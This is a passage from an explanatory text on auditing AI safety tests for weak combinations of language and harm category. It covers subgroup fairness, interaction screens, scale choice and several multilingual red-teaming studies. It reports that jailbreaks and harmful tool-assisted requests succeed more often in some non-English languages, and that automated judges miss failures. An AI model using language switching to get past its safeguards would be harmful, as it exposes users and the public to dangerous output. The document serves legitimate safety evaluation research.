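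In the 9,000-prompt test with one bad cell, the totals for Swahili and for weapons showed a faint trace of the problem. Here the totals show no trace, because each disadvantaged group shares its row and its column with a favoured one. A search that checked single attributes first and followed up only the suspicious ones would find nothing to follow up.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness for a large class of groups at once. A classifier satisfies their definition, subgroup fairness, if every group in the class meets this condition:

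(group's share of the population) × |rate in the group − overall rate| ≤ γ

The rate can be the share of people the classifier accepts, and γ is the largest weighted gap the auditor will tolerate. In the hiring table, Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 10 points below average, so their weighted gap is 2.5 points. A second version of the definition covers only people the classifier should reject and compares how often it wrongly accepts them. The failure rate is the natural choice for a safety test.

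The auditor has to fix the class of groups in advance, for example as every conjunction of recorded attributes.

The weight makes it possible to estimate all the gaps together. With d yes-or-no attributes there are at least 2ᵈ groups, but the number of examples needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to d. Measuring the failure rate precisely in a single cell can still take hundreds of prompts, as noted earlier. But a small cell has a small weighted gap however badly the model does there, so a rough estimate of its failure rate is enough to estimate the weighted gap precisely.

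### Why the search is hard

The remaining obstacle is computing time. To see why, suppose that a classifier accepts half of all applicants, and that an auditor tries to predict its decisions from group membership alone, guessing "accept" for members of one group and "reject" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

1/2 + 2 × (group's share) × (rate in the group − 1/2)

so the group with the largest weighted gap above the average is also the best predictor. In the extreme case of Kearns and colleagues, Black men are a quarter of the population and the classifier accepts them all. Guessing "accept" only for Black men is right 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or three-quarters, of the time. For a group with a rate below average, the auditor swaps the guesses.

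Computer scientists call this kind of prediction problem agnostic learning, because the learner must find a good rule within a fixed class without assuming that any rule in the class is perfect. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning, in which the learner only has to beat guessing whenever some rule in the class does. Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even when the rules are simple conjunctions.

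This result concerns the worst case and matters little for a test with few attributes, where a computer can check every slice. The difficulty arises with many attributes, or with groups that depend on a weighted sum of them. Because of the equivalence, an auditor can use an ordinary learning method to find mistreated groups in a dataset if that method predicts the decisions well there. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on data with 18 protected attributes.

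Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, point out that such shortcuts come with no guarantee. The auditor can directly check any mistreated group that regression finds, but if regression finds none, it may still have missed one.

Hsu and colleagues looked for cases in which an efficient audit can give a guarantee. They studied halfspaces, groups made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above some threshold. When the attributes follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and the threshold is at the average, each group contains half the population. For this case, they gave an efficient algorithm that finds a group treated almost as badly as the worst one, with a gap as small as the auditor likes. When the threshold can be anywhere, and groups can therefore be small, they proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit,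 even with Gaussian data. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is computationally hard. Under that assumption, it is hard even to detect that a mistreated group exists, let alone identify it.

Neither result applies directly to a table of languages and harm categories, because such data are not Gaussian. But both results suggest that guarantees are harder to get for small groups, where safety testers most want them.

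Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, to find the conjunction with the largest weighted gap. The answer is exact, but the search can be slow in the worst case. They also prove that this conjunction is the group with the largest difference between its share of the positive decisions and its share of the negative ones. In the 9,000-prompt test, Swahili weapons requests account for 7.4% of the unsafe answers and 0.3% of the safe ones, a difference of 7.0 points. Exact search becomes practical for more problems each year as the software improves. Hsu and colleagues warn, though, that commercial solvers gain some of their speed from shortcuts and rounding, so a result showing no mistreated group is not quite a proof that none exists.

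### What the weighting hides

The same test shows what the weight does to a small cell. These are the weighted gaps for the three groups that contain the bad cell:

| Group | Share of the test | Failure rate above the overall rate | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Swahili prompts | 10% | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |
| All weapons prompts | 5.6% | 3.5 points | 0.20 points |
| Swahili and weapons | 0.56% | 37.0 points | 0.21 points |

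By this measure, a cell where the model fails on 40% of prompts is hardly worse than a language where it fails slightly more often than average. A weighted gap can't exceed the group's share of the prompts, so an auditor who set γ at 1 point would pass every cell with less than 1% of the prompts, even one where the model failed on every prompt.

*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) objects that a definition meant to protect minorities should not allow tiny groups to be treated very unfairly. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes two alternatives that ignore group size. Differential fairness limits the ratio between the rates of any two groups, and max-min fairness compares the best-treated group with the worst-treated one.

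Both need a failure rate for every group, including those with almost no data. To estimate one, testers often add some imaginary examples of each outcome to every group. If a group has three safe answers and a tester adds one safe and one unsafe answer, its estimated failure rate is 20%. Adding a tenth of an answer of each kind instead gives 3%. Molina and Loiseau warn that when most groups have this little data, the choice of imaginary examples almost entirely determines the result. They propose letting a small share of comparisons between people exceed the limit, but this can still leave a sufficiently small group unprotected.

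Small samples have also been a problem in court. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman challenged the company's promotions, and the court allowed her to use statistics on Black women only. It ruled that she had not made a prima facie case, partly because promoting two Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap she alleged. Crenshaw observes that the sample was too small for the plaintiff to prove any discrimination.

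Unlike Moore, safety testers can enlarge a small sample by writing more prompts. If they add 450 Swahili weapons requests to the 50 in the test and the model still fails on 40% of them, the weighted gap rises from 0.21 to 1.9 points, although the model has not changed. For a cell where failures could cause serious harm, it is better to collect enough prompts for a reliable failure rate and report that rate unweighted.

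### Two questions about one cell

The auditor can ask whether a cell's failure rate is too high, and separately whether it is higher than the cell's attributes predict. The answers need not agree. Here the developer's limit is 5%, and the prediction comes from adding the separate effects of language and harm:

| Failure rate in the cell | Predicted by addition | Above the 5% limit? | Interaction? |
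|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| 14% | 14% | Yes | No |
| 3% | 14% | No | Yes |
| 3% | 3% | No | No |

In the third row, something about the combination protects the user, as the corrective conditions in DivExplorer's results did.

Many audits of language models report an intersectional effect when a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone, but this criterion doesn't properly answer either question. Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary requests, 6% of those in Swahili and 10% of those about weapons. If the effects add, Swahili raises the failure rate by 4 points and weapons by 8, so the model fails on 14% of Swahili requests about weapons. The combination meets the criterion because 14% is higher than both 6% and 10%, even though the attributes don't interact.

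The criterion can also miss an interaction when the separate effects point in opposite directions. Suppose the usual failure rate is 10%, Swahili raises it to 18%, and a translation format lowers it to 4%. Adding the two effects gives an expected rate of 12% for Swahili prompts in that format. If the model fails on 17% of them, the interaction is 5 percentage points, but the criterion does not flag it because 17% is less than 18%.

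### The Additive Intersectional Screen

In *LLM GerryMandering* (November 2026), Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues measured how often the usual criterion goes wrong and proposed a replacement, the Additive Intersectional Screen. They tested language models on 10,000 invented Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. The models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression, which the researchers also combined into nine trait scores. They examined 738 cells, each a pair of attribute values shared by at least 50 personas.

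The screen first fits a linear regression to all the answers:

predicted answers = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

Each term in the regression is the effect of one of the persona's attribute values, and there are no terms for combinations. The regression includes all six attributes because a cell might, for example, contain many poor personas. If the model included only the two attributes that define the cell, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction.

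Next, the screen subtracts the predicted answers from the actual ones and averages these residuals over the personas in a cell. The additive residual distance is the size of this average. With nine trait scores, the average has nine components, and the distance is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The screen then uses a Freedman–Lane null to estimate how large a distance chance could produce. This null keeps each persona's predicted answers and randomly flips the signs of the residuals. A standard permutation test, which shuffles identities among the personas, would remove the separate effects along with the interactions. Because identity does affect the answers, almost any real cell would then stand out.

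For example, a cell of four personas might have residuals of 3, 2, 4 and 3 on one trait, which average 3. Of the 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to them, only all plus and all minus give an average at least 3 away from zero. A real interaction pushes the residuals in a cell in the same direction, so random signs tend to cancel it. The full procedure refits the regression to 2,000 datasets with randomly assigned signs, adjusts for cell size, and sets a threshold intended to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

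### How well the screen works

To count false findings, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the separate effects and removing all interactions. They then planted interactions of known size to measure recall. They also tried the usual criterion with the Freedman–Lane null, to see whether a better null was all it needed:

| What the method measures | Null | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
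|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Worse than each attribute alone | Freedman–Lane | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Distance from the additive prediction | Freedman–Lane | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

When identities were shuffled, the usual criterion produced at least one false finding in every dataset. The better null removed nearly all of these false findings, but the criterion's recall was then only 32%, compared with 84% for the screen.

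The planted interactions favored the screen because they copied a pattern it had already found in real answers. When the researchers planted an interaction in a single questionnaire item, the screen found 53% of the planted cells. A separate regression for each item found 97% of them, but only about half of its flags were correct.

Much of the gain in recall also depends on having several outcomes. The usual criterion was worst at finding interactions that changed traits the separate attributes did not. It did about as well as the screen when the interaction pushed the answers further in the same direction as the separate attributes. A safety test with one failure rate per cell has only one outcome, so its auditor would benefit mainly from the better null.

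That null would need checking first, because it assumes that residuals are about equally likely to be positive or negative. When a model fails on 3% of prompts, the failures have residuals of +97 points and the other 97% of answers have residuals of −3. The screen kept its error rate near 5% on some synthetic data that broke this assumption, but those data imitated questionnaire answers rather than rare failures.

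### Interactions in 13 models

On the real answers of 13 open models, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) using the nine trait scores. The usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine cells were on both lists, so the usual criterion missed more than half of the interactions that the screen flagged, and it flagged about 43 cells that the screen did not.

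Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the strongest interactions in every model. But one strong cell also affects the interaction estimates for neighbouring cells in the table. In the earlier 400-prompt test, the model failed on 50% of Swahili weapons requests and on 2% to 4% of the rest. An additive model predicts a 38.5% failure rate for Swahili weapons requests (27% for Swahili plus 26% for weapons minus 14.5% overall), which leaves a residual of 11.5 points. The other three cells have residuals of the same size. Rahul and colleagues saw this effect with queer men, a cell that the screen had flagged in 12 models. When they added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four.

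They ran the screen on five of the models with 5,000 new personas, and about half of the flagged cells were significant again. The smaller sample probably explains some of the losses. The strongest cells mostly replicated, but the direction of their effects was less stable. With the original wording, models typically gave queer transgender personas less anxiety than the two labels separately predicted. This effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts.

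For cells that were too small to test, the researchers wrote each persona in four versions, changing two labels and leaving everything else the same. One set changed Brahmin to Dalit, a group at the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy, and rich to poor working class. If the two effects simply added, changing caste would have the same effect on rich and poor personas. In 12 of the 13 models it did not, and the interaction was clearly larger than in a comparison set with two minor label changes. The screen had not detected this interaction because it included too few poor Dalit personas. A safety tester can use the same four-version design with requests that differ only in language and one other attribute.

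### How rounding creates interactions

The screen controls errors less well when answers are whole numbers, as the models' answers were. When Rahul and colleagues rounded synthetic answers to the questionnaires' scales, the screen falsely flagged at least one cell in 20% of datasets, four times the target. Other published methods did so in 73% to 100% of datasets.

The 20% figure excludes flags in cells where rounding alone creates an interaction large enough to detect. A stricter count, which treats every flag as false, gives 40%. The researchers report both because their preregistered plan did not mention the exclusion.

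Rounding can turn additive effects into an interaction. In the researchers' example, a persona has an underlying score of 2.2, and the model rounds scores below 2.5 down to 2. Two attributes each add 0.2. With one of them, the score is 2.4 and the answer stays at 2. With both, the score is 2.6 and the answer becomes 3. The effects add on the underlying scale, but neither attribute changes the answer on its own. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, and false flags fell to 4.7%. The screen had been detecting interactions that exist in the rounded answers but not in the underlying scores.

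A judge's verdict is an even coarser rounding, because it reduces an answer to safe or unsafe. If two attributes each make answers slightly more detailed, the judge could rate the answers safe when either attribute is present alone and unsafe when both are.

### The answer depends on the scale

Even without rounding, an interaction can appear or disappear with the scale on which the auditor combines the effects. The example with failure rates of 2%, 6% and 10% gives three different predictions for the cell with both attributes:

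| Scale | Calculation | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | 2% + 4 points + 8 points | 14% |
| Odds | (2/98) × 3.13 × 5.44 = 0.348 | 26% |
| Ratios | 2% × 3 × 5 | 30% |

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of safe answers. Swahili raises the odds from 2/98 to 6/94, a factor of 3.13, and weapons raises them by a factor of 5.44. Applying both factors to 2/98 gives odds of 0.348, which correspond to a failure rate of 0.348/1.348, or 26%.

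Suppose the model fails on 22% of Swahili weapons requests. That is 8 points above the prediction from addition, 4 points below the prediction from multiplying odds, and 8 points below the prediction from multiplying ratios. From the same correct data, one auditor could report that the two attributes make each other worse and another that they partly cancel out. With only 50 prompts in the cell, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the data would not clearly contradict any of the three predictions.

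Differences in rates show how many extra unsafe answers the combination produces per 100 prompts. But adding differences can predict impossible rates, such as the −9.5% that an additive model gives for English drug requests in the 400-prompt test. Adding effects on the log-odds scale keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression and item response models, which are commonly used to analyze test results, work this way. An auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results and name it in the report.

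Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. In the 9,000-prompt test, neither Swahili nor weapons has any effect without the other, so the expected rate for the combination is the usual 2.8% on every scale, far below the actual 40%. In the hiring table, being a woman lowers the chance of a job for Black applicants and raises it for white ones, and stretching or compressing the scale can't make these opposite effects equal.

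If two attributes each raise the failure rate alone, and raise it more together, there is always some scale on which their effects add. Under the usual criterion, this pattern counts as intersectional.

### Why a cell without an interaction may still need fixing

Crenshaw wrote that Black women often experience the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex, and that they sometimes experience discrimination specifically as Black women. An audit that reported only interactions between race and sex would leave out the combined effects.

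Auditors would make the same mistake if they dismissed the cell with a 14% failure rate because adding the separate effects predicts 14%. The model gives unsafe answers in that cell seven times as often as it does to ordinary requests, and being able to predict that rate doesn't make the answers less dangerous. An interaction also doesn't always involve harm. The difference in anxiety for queer transgender personas was typically 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and anxiety here is a trait that the models attribute to invented people. Rahul and colleagues say that auditors must judge harm separately.

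Knowing whether the effects interact still helps in choosing a remedy. If the effects add, removing the general weakness in Swahili takes 4 points off this cell and every other Swahili cell, and also removing the weakness on weapons brings this cell down to 2%. In the 9,000-prompt test, the model has no general weakness in Swahili to remove, so the developer needs to work on that combination specifically.

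Mistaking added effects for an interaction can make a remedy too narrow. In *Payne v Travenol*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, a court found extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but awarded back pay only to Black women, because it had not let them represent Black men. Similarly, if a model is weak on Swahili in general, training it only on Swahili weapons requests leaves it weak on other Swahili prompts.

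## Language crossed with harm category in safety tests

The weak cell of Swahili weapons requests in the earlier examples is invented, but several teams have crossed language with harm category in real tests. In early 2025, public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a joint test of this kind, led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise.

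### Two models in ten languages

The teams tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and published the results under the names Model A and Model B. They started with 699 prompts in five categories: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating these into nine other languages produced over 6,000 new prompts. A third language model and people who knew each language both judged the answers, and the published safety rates use the human labels.

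On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. Acceptance rates were usually slightly higher in English, but those for all the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate.

Results varied more by harm category. Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, about 8 points below the best of them for Model A and 14 points below for Model B.

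Averages hid some of these differences. French and English differed by only about 1 point overall, but both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts. The jailbreaking gap amounts to 20 to 25 of the 251 prompts. The privacy set had only 36 prompts, so that gap comes from two or three of them and could easily be chance. Results on jailbreaking also varied by type of attack. In French, both models handled one type safely over 90% of the time and another only 20% of the time.

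Japan's team also found that the gap between languages varied by harm category. Jailbreaking attempts against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On 48 privacy prompts, the same model gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt.

The Korean team compared models' answers to the same jailbreaking prompts in Korean and English. In 127 cases, the answers differed in content and the attack worked in only one language, which was Korean 98 times and English 29 times. If language made no difference, the split would be about even.

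Some combinations of language and harm category were not tested. The Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only part of the test and left out jailbreaking, so averaging over the prompts they did use would make those languages look safer than the rest.

The language of a prompt also doesn't reliably predict the language of the answer. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the others in Mandarin. Over 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English.

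### When a judge's errors depend on the language

Vij and colleagues report how often the LLM judge and the human annotators disagreed:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The French team agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether it counted as a refusal, so some of the disagreement was not about safety.

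In Japanese, however, the disagreement did concern safety. Of 400 answers from one model, the judge labelled 41 unacceptable and the annotators 81. The annotators' 81 included all 41, so the judge missed about half of the failures and raised no false alarms. For the other model, it found 11 of 30 failures. Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details.

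If a model's true failure rate is p, and the judge catches a share c of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured failure rate is

c × p + f × (1 − p)

With the Japanese figures for the first model, c is 0.51 and f is 0, so a true failure rate of 20% is measured as about 10%. If the true rate in English is 10% and the judge makes no mistakes there, the measured rates in the two languages are about the same, and the comparison doesn't show that the model fails twice as often in Japanese.

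The judge's errors can also create a false slice. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 5% in both languages, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of safe answers in one of them, its measured rate will be 12.6%. Kenya's team found safe Swahili answers that the judge had marked unsafe.

Correcting each language separately may not be enough, because the judge's errors also depended on the category. In English, most disagreements were about privacy. In every other language where the teams tested jailbreaking, most disagreements were about jailbreaking. An auditor who finds a weak cell should therefore have someone read answers from it, including some the judge called safe.

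Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe another way audits can overlook a badly served language. They tested how well five open moderation systems could tell hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did worse than individual native-speaking annotators. A system that handles a language poorly may flag almost nothing in it, so it will rarely flag a harmless message. If auditors count only wrongly flagged messages, the language the system handles worst can look the most fairly treated.

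Human labels have problems too. Most languages in the joint exercise had few annotators. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may partly explain why they never overruled one of its "unacceptable" labels. Still, over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the models' answers, not from how people judged them.

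### English's lead among AI agents

The same network of public bodies later tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or web search to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* covers two risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language. This time, the annotators did not see the judges' verdicts before annotating.

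*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, compared with roughly 35% across all languages. Only one of the two models did better in English, and the languages did not rank consistently for either risk.

The test was too small to support many conclusions about individual languages. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and each combination of model and language had only one run. Translation also caused failures unrelated to safety. For example, a name might change in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, so the tool failed.

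Judging was also harder. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with the human annotators of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so ranking languages by the judges' labels would tend to make Mandarin look worse than it was.

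### An equation that separates language from prompt

A low score in one language can mean that the model is weaker in that language, the language is harder for all models, or a few prompts are difficult only in that language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together.

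The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts, each in ten languages, covering 18 harm categories. Crossing language with harm category gives 180 cells, as in the earlier examples, with an average of 17.5 prompts in each. They tested 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of which were the same few models at different randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, giving 1.9 million responses in total.

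For prompt i, configuration j and language l, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θⱼ is how safe the configuration is in English.
- δⱼₗ is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in language l.
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
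- γₗ is the extra difficulty of language l for every prompt and configuration.
- τᵢₗ is any further difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

A configuration with θ = 3 has a σ(3), or 95%, chance of answering safely in English when the prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. If Swahili has a γ of 1 and δ is 0, the chance drops to σ(2), or 88%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the chance drops to σ(0), or 50%. Most of the drop then comes from something specific to that prompt in Swahili, which general Swahili training might not fix.

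The data alone cannot determine all these terms, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values would give the same predictions. The researchers therefore set γ, δ and τ to zero in English. They also picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ values near zero, and assumed that most of the other τ values were small. These choices affect the results. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, the lists of the 100 highest τ values shared roughly 55 prompts on average.

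The equation has no term for harm category. Zhang and colleagues looked at categories afterwards, by checking which prompts had high τ values. The equation also has no term for one model's weakness on one prompt in one language, because all 61 configurations share the same τ. If only one configuration failed on Swahili weapons requests, τ would barely change. An auditor of a single model would therefore need to compare the model's actual failure rate in each cell with the rate the equation predicts.

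### What the item response study found

Configurations differed mostly along one dimension, in that those that refused one kind of harm more often tended to refuse the others more often too. The researchers tested this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden traits behind many correlated results. The strongest trait accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was 3.3, just above the researchers' minimum of 3 for treating safety as one trait.

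This result does not rule out weak cells. It describes how the configurations differ from one another, and a generally safe model can still do worse on weapons than on privacy. A failure in just one of the 180 cells would also have little effect on the strongest trait.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's failure rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each, so the 22 cases are not independent. On XSafety, which used six languages that MultiJail lacks, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, with eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT than on MultiJail. The pattern therefore appears in both tests, but the models that show it partly differ.

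The highest τ values clustered in theft, property crime and weapons, while more abstract harms such as discrimination had lower values. The highest values were also more common in lower-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the group of 40 were clearly harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

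The τ values captured a stable pattern. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The full equation correctly ranked a random pair of one safe and one unsafe result 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ.

### Checks for mistranslation and incomprehension

A model that misunderstands a request can appear to refuse it. This could explain why Grok looked safer outside English, so Zhang and colleagues had another language model check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding. It found them in 2.2% of the answers. Correcting for those answers changed failure rates by less than 1%, and Grok still did 6 to 9 points worse in English than in the lower-resource languages.

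A bad translation can also change what a prompt asks for. Native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the prompts. One translation turned an idiom about stealing a car into a phrase about warming it up.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 prompts with the highest τ had severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. An auditor who ranks prompts by language gap will therefore find a higher rate of translation errors at the top of the list than in the test as a whole.

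Prompts can show large gaps even when they are translated well. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned US-specific institutions or slurs, while others kept their literal meaning but sounded less threatening in the target language. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are.

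Disagreement between judges was a smaller concern. Three LLM judges disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the most extreme τ values and on 9.8% of the others, but across all pairs, disagreement correlated only weakly with how extreme τ was. A bigger problem for any safety score is that a language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, so answering one of those may not be a failure.

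### Tool use and the ceiling effect

An AI agent can stop a harmful request at more than one point. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a harmful request together with a web address. Each model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. The 296 requests covered seven categories in English, Chinese, Hindi and four lower-resource languages: Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

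The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in other languages. The average rose for every model. The first four columns below are the study's results by category, and the last shows how far the share of requests without a fetch fell:

| Category (number of requests) | Fetched, English | Fetched, lower-resource languages | Gap | Fall in requests without a fetch |
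|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and bullying (17) | 8.2% | 59% | 51.2 points | 56% |
| General harm (18) | 31.7% | 75% | 43.2 points | 63% |
| Illegal activity (48) | 19.0% | 58% | 38.9 points | 48% |
| Misinformation (41) | 45.1% | 76% | 30.6 points | 56% |
| Chemical and biological (42) | 27.9% | 53% | 25.5 points | 35% |
| Cybercrime (50) | 44.0% | 67% | 23.4 points | 42% |
| Copyright (80) | 88.2% | 99% | 10.3 points | 87% |

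The language gap is largest for harassment and smallest for copyright, but a ceiling effect limits the copyright gap. The models already fetched the page for 88.2% of copyright requests in English, so the rate could rise by at most 11.8 points, and it rose by 10.3.

The last column divides each gap by the English rate, which is the largest the gap could be. The models declined to fetch for 11.8% of copyright requests in English but only about 1.5% in the lower-resource languages, an 87% drop. By this measure, copyright has the largest language effect. Neither ranking suits every purpose, as with the choice between differences and odds. The point gap shows how many more requests get through, and an auditor who reports it should also give the English rate.

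The copyright cell also needs attention because the model fetches the page for 88% of such requests in English. It resists few of them in any language, so a search for language gaps would rank this category last.

A ceiling effect also weakens one of the study's controls. Nawal and colleagues tried harmless requests to check whether models use tools more in other languages regardless of harm. In the four commercial models, the fetch rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed at about 95% and could have risen by only about 5 points. If Igbo had raised the odds of a fetch equally for both kinds of request, the harmless rate would have reached about 99%. It did not, so the control is still evidence against a general increase, but weaker evidence than the contrast between a 34-point rise and a flat rate might suggest.

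### From a tool call to a harmful answer

In the commercial models, the share of requests that led to both a fetch and a harmful answer was 17.7% in English and between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, also fetched pages more often in the other languages, but a smaller share of the answers that followed were harmful.

Those small models often didn't understand the requests. When asked to summarise the requests, they identified the goal of 99.2% of the English ones but only 10.0% of the Igbo ones. An automated audit of their harmless answers classed 70% of the English answers and 27% of the Igbo answers as refusals. Most of the remaining Igbo answers were unusable. A safety score that counts every harmless answer as a success would credit these models for failing to understand. Zhang and colleagues found little of this problem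 in Grok, a much more capable model, so auditors need to repeat the check for each model they test.

The two studies' results for English seem to conflict. English had the lowest fetch rate here but the highest failure rate for many configurations in the item response study. The studies measured different behaviour, and the ten models tested here included none from Grok or DeepSeek, the two families that always did worst in English.

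Translation explains part of the gap in fetching. When the researchers kept only Igbo requests that several checks had judged faithful, the gap from English, averaged over all ten models, shrank from 27.5 points to 23.3. They also translated the Igbo requests back into English and gave them to the commercial models. The fetch rate was 50.0%, below the 73.3% for Igbo but above the 39.1% for the original English. Some of the difference therefore remained when the models read English, perhaps because two rounds of translation had softened the wording.

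### What 25 prompts can settle

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a test small enough to run on a laptop. Llama 3.1 8B was given 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small safety classifier judged its answers.

Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so it would have looked safer in Yoruba. This left 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which come with background text.

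The failure rate on the contextual requests was 0% in English (0 of 25) and 24% in Swahili (6 of 25). The 95% interval runs from 0% to 13.3% for English and from 11.5% to 43.4% for Swahili, so the data are compatible with a true rate of about 12% in both. An exact test comparing the two cells gives a p-value of 0.022, which is not significant after correcting for the ten cells outside English. The other four languages had between three and six failures each, far too few to rank them.

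Pooling both kinds of request gives stronger evidence on a broader question, whether the model fails more often outside English. It failed in 35 of 375 tries in other languages and in none of 75 tries in English (p = 0.13%). Reusing the same requests in every language does not undermine this result, because each translation can be compared with its English original.

The comparison between contextual and standard requests is much less secure. Outside English, the failure rate was 19% for contextual requests and 4% for standard ones. But if the same requests failed in several languages, the 24 contextual failures could come from as few as six of 25 requests, and the 11 standard failures from as few as four of 50. That would be weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of request.

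Neither figure accounts for errors by the judge. A classifier with no false alarms in English and a 9% false-alarm rate in the other languages would produce the same pooled result even if the model never failed. Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked the six Yoruba failures on contextual requests. Reading all 35 flagged answers would be a quick next step and do more to show whether the failures are real than another significance test.

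### Harms that translated prompts miss

Translation can remove the harm from a prompt. In the joint exercise, the English word "forge" became the more neutral Malay word for "copy". Judging a prompt in a different country can also remove the harm. Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese answers, and one request in the Cantonese copyright cell involved a T. S. Eliot poem that had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request did not infringe copyright there.

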